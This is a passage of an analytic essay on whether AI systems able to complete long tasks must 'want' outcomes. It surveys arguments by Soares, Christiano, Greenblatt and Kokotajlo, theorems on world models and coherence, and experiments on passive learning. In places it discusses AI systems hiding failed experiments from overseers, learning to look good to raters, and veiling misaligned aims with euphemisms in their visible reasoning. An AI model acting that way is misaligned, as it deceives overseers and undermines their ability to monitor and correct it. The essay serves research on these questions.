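- It might ask for observations as they come in and recommend one step at a time. Then people have to worry about the oracle itself, and the word "oracle" only makes them feel safer than they are.

He granted that some impressive results might not need any of this. A cure for cancer, for example, might come from an enormous amount of very fast trial and error.

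An oracle might also do the adapting inside its own reasoning. One participant saw no reason why an oracle couldn't design a fusion power plant and explain how to get the materials and manage the construction, all without wanting anything. Another answered that an oracle good enough to do this would have to anticipate obstacles and revise the plan before construction began, and might have to be better at this than an agent, because it couldn't wait to see which ones arose. If so, its thinking would resemble an agent's even though it had never steered anything. The second participant therefore doubted that wanting in the behaviourist sense was quite the right property to think about, since it depends on an AI's interface with the world rather than on how the AI thinks.

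### Asking about X, then about Y

Soares's critics defend the arrangement he thinks is falsely reassuring, in which a system takes in observations and recommends one step at a time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether a system that is good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" also wants X. He proposed finding out by asking the same system about Y. If it answers equally well, then it has a set of procedures for working out which actions lead to which consequences, and X came from the person asking.

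Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, added that people can ask the question again each time something happens. In the enzyme search, the head of the laboratory could ask every morning for the best next experiment and attach the project log, so each day's question would include any earlier setbacks. Over ten experiments, the model would handle only the ten results that occurred, so nobody would have to write out a million branches.

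The compressed-plan argument doesn't seem to rule out Greenblatt's arrangement. It shows that something has to think about each result after it arrives, which the model does in that arrangement, but not that whatever does the thinking must keep the target from one morning to the next.

Christiano made a similar point about Soares's example of a series of novels. A writer, human or machine, can foreshadow later events without holding an intention for years, by deciding what will happen, noting it down, and writing each chapter with the note in view.

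He accepted that people are free to define wanting as Soares does. His complaint was that the word then changes its meaning halfway through the case for danger. People can read the following two sentences as parts of one argument:

- If people use an AI to achieve a long-range task, the system as a whole wanted, by definition, to achieve it.
- If an AI wants something, it will undermine the tests and safety measures that stand in its way.

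In the first sentence, an AI wants X if, when someone asks for X, it proposes good ways to get X and adapts them to obstacles. People can change what the AI wants in this sense by typing a different request. The second sentence is plausible only if the AI has a preference that people cannot easily change or check for, such as a stable preference about its own training. Christiano called the step from the first meaning to the second a sleight of hand because the definition doesn't support it.

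He also questioned Soares's claim, in the 2023 post, that AI systems did not yet show much want-like behaviour. A language model connected to tools would already act towards whatever goal its prompt named, suggest ways round obstacles, and often succeed. By Soares's definition, it wanted things. Either that definition is sufficient, and Soares's opening observation was false, or wanting requires something stronger, and the five steps don't establish it.

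Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that wanting is a spectrum. He thought language models with suitable prompts and scaffolds did want things, but were not very far along the spectrum compared with humans or the AI systems he expected later. This deals with the complaint about Soares's opening observation but not the one about danger. Being far along this spectrum means getting past more obstacles on the way to a given target, and a system could do that while still taking its target from the prompt.

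Christiano thinks future systems probably will come to want things, but for a different reason. He thinks a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something correlated with it. He expects this tendency to grow with competence in general and sees no special role for long tasks. He also asked for falsifiable predictions from Soares's view.

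### Training on one hour at a time

A defender of Soares might reply that developers can't build a system this good at advancing six-month projects without training it on six-month results, and that such training would give it long-range wants. Greenblatt gave a counterexample in which developers want an AI to accomplish objectives over six months. A human reviews what the AI did in each one-hour stretch and rates how good those actions seem for the long-term objective. The developers train on these ratings alone, so the score never depends on how the project turns out.

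A system that is active for forty hours a week works about a thousand hours in six months. Rating each hour separately therefore yields about a thousand ratings per six-month project, whereas training on outcomes would yield one score, at the end. Greenblatt noted that training mostly on long-run results is very expensive, even when "long-run" means two hours.

He thought a system trained this way was far more likely to want to act in ways a human rater would approve of, or to want some other proxy, than to want the long-term outcome. The difference would show when the rater disapproves of something that helps bring about the outcome. For example, hiding a failed experiment from the company might keep the funding coming and so make success with the enzyme more likely. Training on outcomes strengthens the hiding if it works, while training on hourly ratings weakens it whenever the rater sees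 it and disapproves. If the rater doesn't see it, the system trained on hourly ratings may learn to look good. That is also a problem, but it concerns the next hour rather than the enzyme.

A drawback of this method is that the rater will mark down some strange but brilliant experiment because she can't see the point of it, and the system will learn to avoid such experiments. Greenblatt accepted that the ratings would differ considerably from the best way of reaching the objective, and said that how much performance this loses depends on the details. He said it was consistent to believe the loss would be immense, but this seemed unclear to him. The disagreement is therefore about the size of the loss, which someone could measure. If a system trained on hourly ratings finished nearly as many projects as one trained on outcomes, then long projects would not require a model with long-range wants.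 If it stalled whenever a project needed an idea its raters could not appreciate, Soares's argument would look much stronger for the hardest projects.

Greenblatt compared such systems to corporations, which achieve long-run goals even though the people doing the work may not want those goals. Another participant objected that the wants are still there, because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. The reply was that a company does contain wants, but it is unclear whether they have to be long-run ones, and how far ahead they look seems to matter a lot for how dangerous the system is. A clerk who wants her manager to be pleased on Friday can help build a railway that will take thirty years, but she has much less reason than the railway's founder to resist its cancellation.

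### Wants that people can control

Kokotajlo thought these objections missed what Soares had claimed. He described Christiano and Greenblatt as asking what happens if a system wants things in a way that people can see and control, for instance by wanting whatever its prompt tells it to want. He agreed that this would be very safe, but said it would still count as wanting. Soares's title says that ability at long tasks correlates with wanting, not with "hidden uncontrollable wanting". Kokotajlo preferred to establish the correlation before arguing about whether people will be able to see and control what later systems want. Including the lack of control in the definition would conflate the two questions.

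This is a fair defence of the narrow claim, but it gives up much of what made the claim alarming, and Soares's wording was less modest than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo said he did not think it would be extremely surprising for a system to have any capabilities without wants, and he expected Soares to agree. Christiano replied by quoting the post's remark about a contradiction or an extreme surprise. That remark is about success at long tasks, not capabilities of every kind, so Kokotajlo's disclaimer does not strictly contradict it. But Christiano also rejected the claim about long tasks.

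Whether people can control a system's wants depends on where its persistence comes from. Greenblatt argued that people wrote and understood the prompts and scaffolds that brought the language-model agents of 2023 back to their target. People could also read the intermediate goals in the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Nobody understood the model itself, but it did not do the retargeting. Greenblatt said this would stop being true if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's power came from that. Another participant thought this quite likely, because of the power it would offer to anyone willing to train an agent that way.

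Developers have since moved in this direction. dxu cites o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, as an example of a shift towards reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, and argues that this basically defeats safety arguments that relied on models imitating people. Others who replied thought this too strong. One expected reinforcement learning that starts from human ways of thinking to produce a very different system from reinforcement learning alone. Another questioned whether the later training changes much inside a model or mainly makes what was already there more reliable. People may keep much of the control that Greenblatt described if the training mainly improves reliability, but if it builds new machinery for persisting, a readable prompt is less reassuring because the persistence now comes from the part of the system that nobody understands.

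Kokotajlo put much of his hope in readable reasoning. He said that if people could keep a model's visible thoughts faithful up to human-level AI and beyond, the outlook would be fairly optimistic. He worried that later systems might learn to use euphemisms when thinking about whether their aims differed from their makers'.

### Where to draw the boundary

Both sides can describe the same machine correctly and still disagree about whether it wants anything, because they may be thinking of different parts of it. One participant in the discussion under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* suggested imagining a box around the system being described. If the box holds only a language model with no goal of its own, its inputs and outputs won't reveal a worrying want, but if it also holds a scaffold that repeatedly prompts the model for ways to advance a project, the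 contents may be very well described as having one. Another comment makes the same point with a pocket calculator, which is still a tool when it sits inside a larger machine that maximises something, even though the larger machine isn't.

This partly answers Christiano's objection. Even if the model would help equally well with Y, the laboratory as a whole has been asking it about X every morning for four months, and anyone who gets in the way of the enzyme has to deal with the whole laboratory. Someone whose supplies the laboratory has taken will not care that the model had no preference. But what people can do about it depends on how the laboratory works internally. The table below describes four versions of the enzyme project and what would happen in each if the company decided it wanted a battery instead.

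| Arrangement | What keeps the enzyme as the target | What happens when the company switches to a battery |
|---|---|---|
| The head of the laboratory puts a new question to the model each morning | The head of the laboratory | She asks about batteries |
| A scaffold shows the model a written objective each morning | A line of text | Someone edits the line |
| The same scaffold calls a model trained on hourly ratings | A line of text, along with a trained habit of doing what a rater would approve of | Someone edits the line, and the habit stays |
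| The model has a standing target of finding enzymes | The model's own parameters | The model goes on leaning towards enzymes until someone retrains it |

Someone who saw only supplies enter the laboratory and an enzyme leave could not tell these four arrangements apart. By Soares's definition, something in the building wants the enzyme in all of them. But the last is the only one in which editing the brief would not redirect the model, so it is the only one in which the model keeps a target regardless of its instructions.

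The participant who proposed the box also described how steering might move into the model over time. As problems get more complicated, waiting for a person to deal with each obstacle becomes inefficient, so there is pressure to let the machinery deal with more of them. Repeated often enough, this could produce a system with dangerous powers, perhaps without anyone having trained a network to have goals about the outside world. The participant was trying to state an opponent's view fairly, and personally saw strong forces against this outcome and many ways to stop short of it. The pressure is real, since a laboratory head who must approve every step will slow down a machine that could take a thousand steps a day. That gives the company a reason to remove her from the project, but it does not show that the project needed to remove her to succeed.

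Soares's argument holds only for the whole arrangement that carries out a project. If a project keeps reaching one particular outcome despite setbacks nobody foresaw, some part of the arrangement must hold the target and bring the work back to it. That part may be a person, a line of text, a trained network or some combination of them, and nothing in the argument favors one over the others. On its own, for example, the model that recovers from 90% of setbacks finishes 12% of projects with twenty setbacks. If a laboratory head catches nine in ten of its lapses, the two together recover from 99% of setbacks and finish 82% of these projects, the same share as a model that recovers from 99% of setbacks without help.

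## What the mathematical results prove

Soares's argument is informal, and people who want a more rigorous one often turn to theorems. Some concern whether anything good at controlling its surroundings must contain a model of them. Others concern whether anything with consistent preferences must act as though it maximises a score. A proof that every system with A also has B does not show that every system with B has A, so it matters whether goals are among a theorem's assumptions or in its conclusion.

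### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator, a system it regulates, and the outcomes the two produce together. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant. The system is the bird and the gun, the regulator is whatever varies in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They counted regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measured variation by entropy, −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

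The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state of the system the best regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't the best. With two outcomes, for example, the entropy falls from 1 bit at 50:50 to 0.97 bits at 60:40. In each state, every action that the best regulator uses must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy. The simplest of the best regulators follows a rule that assigns one action to each state, and Conant and Ashby called such a rule a model of the system.

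This sense of "model" is so weak that a rule assigning the same action to every state qualifies. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that good agents need one. The theorem is also no evidence about goals, because by its entropy measure a hunter who always misses is as successful as one who always hits.

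John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, repaired the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. In his version, the regulator receives information in two parts and has to choose how much of the first to keep until the second arrives.

Suppose instruments take overnight readings from a sample that may be contaminated, and a controller can keep only a short note of the readings. In the morning it receives an order and has to act on the order and the note alone. If the order is always to discard the sample when contamination is more likely than not, the note only has to record "discard" or "keep". If the order could set any probability as the threshold for discarding, such as 3% one day and 60% the next, the note has to record the probability of contamination.

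Wentworth proved the general version, which assumes that the regulator makes the best possible decisions while storing as little information as possible. It also assumes that later information determines which problem the regulator faces, and that the problems vary enough that whenever two sets of earlier readings justify different probabilities for the system's states, at least one problem requires different decisions. Under these assumptions, what the regulator stores is equivalent to the probability of each state of the system, given the earlier readings.

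The system's internal record of its environment deserves to be called a model, and the system needs one because its tasks vary. But its goals come from outside, and the proof depends on those goals being able to change. A controller with a single permanent goal could manage with a less detailed record.

### Robust agents and causal models

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a related result about knowledge of causes. The agent makes one decision based on some observations, and a fixed utility function scores the result. Somebody then changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where every patient has had a drug that cures some diseases and has side effects. A robust agent does nearly as well as possible after every such change, without retraining.

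Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all such problems, the decisions of a perfectly robust agent determine the causal relations among all the variables that affect its score. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible score, the recovered probabilities have small errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

Suppose, for example, that treatment is worth +1 for a patient who is ill and −1 for one who is healthy, and that 30% of the ward is ill. An investigator knows the payoffs but not the 30%. She asks the doctor whether he would treat a randomly chosen patient if an accident had made a fraction q of the ward ill, regardless of their earlier health, and repeats the question for different values of q. The share of ill patients would be q + 0.3(1 − q), so he switches to treating when this passes one half, at q = 2/7. She can calculate the 30% from that switching point.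 The proof extends this method to whole networks of causes, using mixtures of many kinds of change.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision has no effect on the environment. It therefore covers a system that only labels X-rays. Such a system may need to know what causes what to stay accurate when conditions change, even though it doesn't steer anything in the hospital. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents whose decisions do affect their environment. They also proved a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions for any utility function over the environment's variables, though somebody still has to choose the function.

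### How a general agent's choices reveal its world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that act repeatedly in an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with a fixed probability, written P below. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The environment has no built-in reward.

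A simple goal is to reach some state, or to take some action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and "or" can join alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might aim either to carry out a repair step by step or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

A general agent, on their definition, is a goal-conditioned policy that does reasonably well on every goal up to some depth n:

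P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy achieves the goal).

The number δ is the failure rate. If the best possible policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent has consistent preferences or that it plans.

Suppose a laboratory robot operates a purification machine, and each run yields a pure sample with probability 0.2. An investigator doesn't know this figure and can observe only the robot's choices. She gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button and then get at most k pure samples in ten runs, or press the right button and then get more than k in ten runs. The robot can't influence the result of a run, so it does best by pressing the button for the more likely outcome.

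| k | At most k pure samples in ten runs | More than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 89% | Right |
| 1 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 2 | 68% | 32% | Left |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | Left |

As the investigator raises k, the robot switches from right to left at k = 2. She divides 2 by the number of runs, ten, and gets 0.2. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point. If it pressed the left button at k = 1, it would succeed at most 38% of the time, but the definition requires at least 56%. By repeating this for every state, action and next state, she can build a complete table of the environment's probabilities, which is all she needs to simulate it.

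In general, the switch comes near the median number of successes, and a less competent agent may switch further from it. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal of ten runs has depth 21, because the robot has to press a button and then, for each run, start the machine and get the required result. With P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.32 / 18), or 0.133. This guarantees only that the true probability lies between about 0.07 and 0.33, although in this example the estimate was exact. A goal of a thousand runs has depth 2,001. With a hundred times as many runs, the bound is a tenth as large, at √(0.32 / 1,800), or 0.013, which puts the true probability between about 0.19 and 0.21.

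The depth of the goals can matter more than the success rate. A robot that achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 2,001 would still reveal the probability to within 0.04, which is a tighter guarantee than for the much more reliable robot at depth 21.

The guarantee is too loose to distinguish some rare events from impossible ones. If P is one in ten thousand, the bound at depth 2,001 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.0003, more than three times P.

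Agents at the other extreme pursue only goals for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even the best such agent's choices reveal nothing about the sizes of the probabilities, because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work.

The definition requires competence at every goal up to depth n, which real agents rarely have. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals. They also tested agents that did not meet the requirement, after training them on records of random actions in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the probabilities they recovered from its choices were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also relaxes the assumption, by treating one transition at a time. It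 requires competence only at goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. An agent that is good with the purification machine but bad with the centrifuge can then be shown to have an accurate model of the purification machine.

### From goals to world models

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older procedures. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem recovers the world model from a policy and the goals given to it.

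It therefore can't show that a capable system must have goals, because the goals are among its assumptions. The investigator, not the agent, supplies each goal, and an agent qualifies only if it does well at whatever she asks, as the obedient system does in the enzyme example.

If the standing-target claim is about logical necessity, the definition provides a counterexample. Each goal in an environment of this kind has a best policy, so a large enough table could list the best policy for every goal up to depth n and follow whichever one matched the investigator's request. This table would be perfectly general in the theorem's sense and would steer very well, but it would have no target between requests. Nobody could build such a table for a realistic environment, so Yudkowsky can still argue that any practical training method produces something different. That argument would be about training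 methods, whereas the theorem applies to a finished policy however it was produced.

The theorem doesn't rule out a standing target either. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 could give up a tenth of its success on every task to pursue some project of its own and still satisfy the definition. The definition also doesn't limit what the agent does after it achieves a goal, or how it behaves when a goal is deeper than n.

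A world model doesn't include goals. Once the investigator has filled in her table, it contains everything that the robot's choices revealed about the purification machine, but it doesn't operate the machine. Richens and colleagues mention proposals to build safe AI as a passive oracle that is essentially a world model, and suggest that people might extract such models from capable agents. They also stress that they have proved only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

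The theorem supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect. If a generally capable agent must already contain an accurate model of its world, nobody can make it safe by keeping it ignorant of how the world works without also reducing its skill at long tasks. Someone who has the model needs to add only a goal and a way to search for plans to steer outcomes. That ease is a good reason for caution, but the model does not supply the goal.

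### Systems that only place bets

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches similar conclusions from weaker assumptions. It assumes good performance on average rather than on every goal, and it allows the system to choose at random. Some of its results also cover environments that the system can't fully observe.

In these partly hidden environments, the system only places bets. An evaluator names a sequence of actions and an event that might follow, and the system bets for or against the event. The environment then runs the named actions regardless of the bet.

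Suppose two different histories end with the same instrument reading, but an event has an 80% chance of following one and a 20% chance of following the other. A system that remembers which history occurred can win 80% of its bets on the event. A system whose memory doesn't distinguish them has to bet the same way after both, so it wins half its bets when the histories are equally common, which is 37.5% below the best possible rate. A system that does well at many such bets must therefore remember whatever distinguishes the histories. This conclusion is about memory and prediction, and it holds even if the system's actions never affect the events it predicts.

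One of Nayebi's corollaries concerns tasks that come from several regimes, where a change of regime reverses the best bet. To do well on them, a system must keep track of which regime it is in. Nayebi compares the resulting internal variables to moods, which affect an animal's behaviour across many tasks. This does not establish anything like a drive, because such a variable could simply record that a supplier has become unreliable, which would affect many of the laboratory's decisions without giving it a new aim. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this sort can prove that a system must distinguish states that its goals never test.

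### Money pumps and expected utility

Coherence arguments go from competence to something like a goal, which is the direction Yudkowsky needs. They usually start with a money pump. Suppose an automated purchasing system prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay £100 to move to a supplier it prefers. If it starts with C, it pays to move to B, then to A, then back to C. It has spent £300 to end up where it began, and anyone who noticed could make it repeat the cycle.

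A theorem due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern describes preferences that avoid this. It concerns preferences over gambles and requires four things of them:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the system prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
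- Independence: mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into both A and B doesn't change which one it prefers.

If a system's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function u such that the system always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, Σ p·u. The argument about AI has the further premise that a highly capable system will not keep throwing away things it values. The conclusion is that such a system should have consistent preferences and act as an expected-utility maximiser.

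The argument assumes that the system has preferences. Nobody can pump money out of a reference work, because it doesn't trade. Even the purchasing system could limit its losses without making its preferences consistent, by refusing to change supplier more than once a year. It would still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but would lose at most £100 a year.

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* is a reply to Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Shah objects that the claim is trivial, because all behaviour maximises some utility function. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about theorems that infer beliefs and utilities from choices. It may be possible to assign a world model and a utility function to a policy that acts purely at random, but acting at random doesn't require learning anything about the world.

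Katja Grace replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues that a system with inconsistent preferences about outcomes loses things it values, which creates pressure to make those preferences consistent. This seems right for a system like the purchasing one, provided that somebody exploits it and that its developers or its training respond to the losses. But the pressure doesn't give preferences to a system that has none.

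The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, made a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley argues that no theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility, though AI safety researchers often claim that such theorems exist. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect and worse in none.

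Much of the dispute concerns completeness. Suppose a system can work on a battery, on an enzyme, or on the same enzyme with an extra £10,000 of funding. It prefers the enzyme project with the extra funding to the one without, but has no preference between the battery and either version of the enzyme project. No single utility function can represent these preferences, because the battery would need the same score as both versions, and the version with extra funding has to score higher than the other.

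A careless system of this kind swaps the funded enzyme project for the battery, then swaps the battery for the unfunded enzyme project, and ends up £10,000 worse off. It can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. Under that rule, it refuses the second swap and keeps the battery. Its preferences remain incomplete, and it has lost nothing by its own standards.

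Some readers of the post replied that the classical theorems are real and relevant, and that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They preferred a looser definition, on which a coherence theorem shows that a system that avoids a particular kind of self-defeating choice can be described as having a matching kind of consistency. This definition is reasonable, but each such theorem then supports only its own kind of consistency, and showing that the system has a single utility function takes further argument.

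The system's apparent preference between the battery and the unfunded enzyme project depends on the order in which people made the offers. After giving up the funded enzyme project, it refuses to swap the battery for the unfunded one, and a defender of coherence arguments could say this shows that it prefers the battery. But a system that started with the battery might have accepted the same swap, because it would not yet have given up anything better. The apparent preference is therefore not a target that the system brought to the negotiation.

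## The argument from learning: can general skills be acquired passively?

The theorems don't cover how a policy is trained. The acquisition claim, which is about training, is that a system can learn general skills only if it is already disposed to steer outcomes or becomes disposed to do so while learning.

Suppose a company trains a network to predict every physics paper and every recorded stream of physical measurements, and then prompts it for the paper that reconciles quantum mechanics with general relativity. Yudkowsky appears to think this would fail, for roughly the following reasons:

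1. Existing records don't contain knowledge that nobody has yet.
2. To get such knowledge, something has to form hypotheses and test them.
3. Testing at random is far too slow, so something has to choose each test in the light of earlier results.
4. A system that does this well in many fields is disposed to steer, if only towards finding things out.

Choosing tests well does save a lot of work. Suppose an enzyme stops working above some temperature between 0°C and 100°C, and a chemist wants to find that temperature to within a tenth of a degree. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten tests are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 2¹⁰, or just over 1,000. If she gets readings at random temperatures instead, she needs about 2,000 to narrow the gap around the answer to an average of a tenth of a degree.

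But "test the middle" is a one-line rule that barely counts as a want. A student who reads the chemist's ten results also learns the temperature as precisely as the chemist did, without choosing any of the tests. So the argument's last step still has to show that the learner itself must do the choosing, and that in hard fields nothing simpler than a disposition to steer can make those choices.

The first step is also open to question, because old records can contain the evidence for a theory that nobody has thought of. A network that predicted physics papers very well would need some model of how physicists come up with hypotheses, and it might then be able to check new ones against recorded measurements or in a simulation. Nobody knows whether prediction training can produce a network that does this.

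A related argument is that training shapes only what the learner was causally responsible for, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever in the network produced a rewarded run. A passenger, for example, sees the same road as the driver but doesn't learn to drive. A child who is handed a science project learns to carry it out, and one who also picks the question finds out whether it was a good choice. Prediction training gives a network no part in choosing what it reads, so on this view the network will lack research taste, the sense, before the results are known, of which experiments are worth doing.

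A base model learns grammar, arithmetic and a good deal of chemistry from text it had no influence over, so the claim that general skills cannot be acquired passively is too strong if taken literally. A narrower claim, that a system can learn to choose only by choosing, is more plausible. Researchers have tested something close to it in animals and in neural networks.

### Active and passive twins

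In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. In each pair, one kitten walked around a chamber while a gondola carried the other through matching views. Only the kittens that walked developed normal visually guided movement. The carried kittens did not extend their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, or avoid visible drops.

The movements of the kitten in the gondola did not affect what it saw, so it could not learn how the two were related. The experiment is good evidence that kittens need to act to learn to control their movements. It doesn't show whether they also need to want things, because both kittens presumably did and only one learned.

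Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a version of this experiment with pairs of networks and Atari video games. Both networks in a pair had the same design and used the same learning rule to estimate how many points each possible action would eventually bring. The active network played the game, usually taking the action it rated highest. Both networks then learned from the same batches of its play, in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn to play well from data that was enough for the active network.

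The likely cause is a kind of error that a network can discover only by acting. Suppose the best move in a position is worth 10 points and a bad move is worth 3, but a network rates the bad move at 12. If the network is playing, it makes the bad move, gets 3 points and lowers its estimate. If it is only watching a twin that rarely makes the bad move, it keeps the wrong estimate and makes the move repeatedly when tested. After 100 million steps of training, the two networks preferred different actions in more than three quarters of the positions that the active network reached.

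Ostrovski and colleagues varied the experiment to see what helped.

| Change to the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| The active network acts at random more often | The passive network gets closer to its twin's score |
| The passive network trains more on the same data | It gets worse |
| 10–20% of the passive network's data comes from its own play | The gap shrinks substantially |
| Half of its data comes from its own play | The gap disappears |
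| The passive network learns to copy its twin's estimates | The gap shrinks greatly, and closes in some games |
| A passive copy of a trained network keeps learning from the original's play | The copy soon plays much worse in all but the easiest games |

This is the best experimental evidence for the narrower version of the argument. The copy started as a good player and lost its skill while learning from a good player's games, so its problem wasn't a lack of ability or of good examples. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that generating at least some of one's own experience is mostly necessary for learning to act.

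The result has two limits. First, the data were narrow, because the networks learned from about the last million steps of one player's games. Other researchers had gotten strong results from passive learning on Atari using a store of 200 million steps, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the larger store explains the difference. An archive of human text is broader still, and it includes many people's mistakes along with what happened next. Second, the experiment doesn't show that the active network needed a stronger disposition to steer. The two networks had the same design and learned to estimate the same scores, but they differed in whether a network's own mistakes affected what it learned from next.

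### How errors build up in imitation

A network that predicts text is imitating, so it doesn't have to estimate the value of actions nobody took. But imitation has a different weakness, which is that one error can lead to more. Suppose a network learns to drive by predicting an expert driver's actions, and gets 1% of them wrong in situations the expert meets. If an error takes it close to the kerb, where the expert never drove, it may make many more errors there.

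*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound on how much an imitator's errors can add up. If the imitator's error rate is e in the situations the expert meets, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then over T steps the imitator's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most eT². With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so it allows an imitator that is right 99% of the time in training to go wrong at all 100 steps.

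The bound is much lower for a learner whose error rate is e in the situations it reaches itself. Its extra cost is at most ueT, where u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, e = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 1.

What an error rate of 1% costs in practice depends on what happens after a mistake:

| After a mistake | Expected bad steps out of 100 |
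|---|---|
| The learner is back on course at the next step | 1 |
| It repeats a wrong yes-or-no answer until a further error flips it back | 29 |
| It leaves the road for good | 37 |
| The most that the classical bound allows | 100 |

To get the smaller bound, Ross and colleagues let the learner act, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each one. They add the answers to the training data, retrain the learner on all the data so far, and repeat. They found that this beat earlier methods in two video games, one of them a car-racing game. The method helps most when mistakes are recoverable. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, even if the expert takes over afterward, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back to eT².

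Developers can collect more demonstrations to lower the 1% error rate that the classical bound takes as given. On the older analysis, the number of demonstrations they need grows with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that it needs to grow only in proportion to the length if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the total score for a run stays within a fixed range regardless of length, the number doesn't need to grow at all.

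Suppose a developer has a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and rejects any that disagrees with the expert in 1,000 recorded runs. A candidate that departs from the expert in a share p of runs survives with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that every surviving candidate departs from the expert in at most ln(1,000,000 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 1,000, or 1.7%, of runs. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the runs. A candidate that has a 1% chance of error at each step, independently of the other steps, would depart from the expert in 63% of hundred-step runs, so the developer would almost certainly reject it within the first dozen runs.

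Foster and colleagues' proof assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates and that each candidate uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed may grow with the square of the task's length unless mistakes are recoverable. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did no worse on longer tasks. Foster and colleagues also proved that consulting the expert during training gives a learner no general advantage without further assumptions about the candidate policies. This weakens the argument that long tasks require active learning, at least where someone can already do the task and has recorded it.

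No network exactly reproduces the way people write, so language models don't meet the condition about the candidates. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that in that case the error from next-token prediction can grow with the length of the text, even when a much better candidate is available. They found the same barrier for any method that adds up a penalty step by step, including methods that consult an expert about situations the learner reaches itself, so the result gives the acquisition claim little support. They also proved that recorded data contain enough information to avoid the problem. The difficulty is extracting it with a practical amount of computing, and consulting the expert more wouldn't remove that difficulty.

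The case for learning through interaction is stronger in physical control than in text. A robot's movements vary continuously, unlike the discrete units of text, and a small deviation can grow at every step. If it grows by 10% each step, it will be nearly 14,000 times larger after a hundred steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when a system may be unstable, like a stick balanced on a fingertip, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in errors. It also shows that plain imitation avoids this growth under certain conditions, such as when the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual behaviour. A company might therefore have to let its laboratory robot practise handling samples, while the model that plans the experiments learns from records.

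### Learning to experiment from a record

A system can imitate well without learning how to discover anything new. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether imitation can also teach a system how to make discoveries. They compare this to asking whether someone could become a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments.

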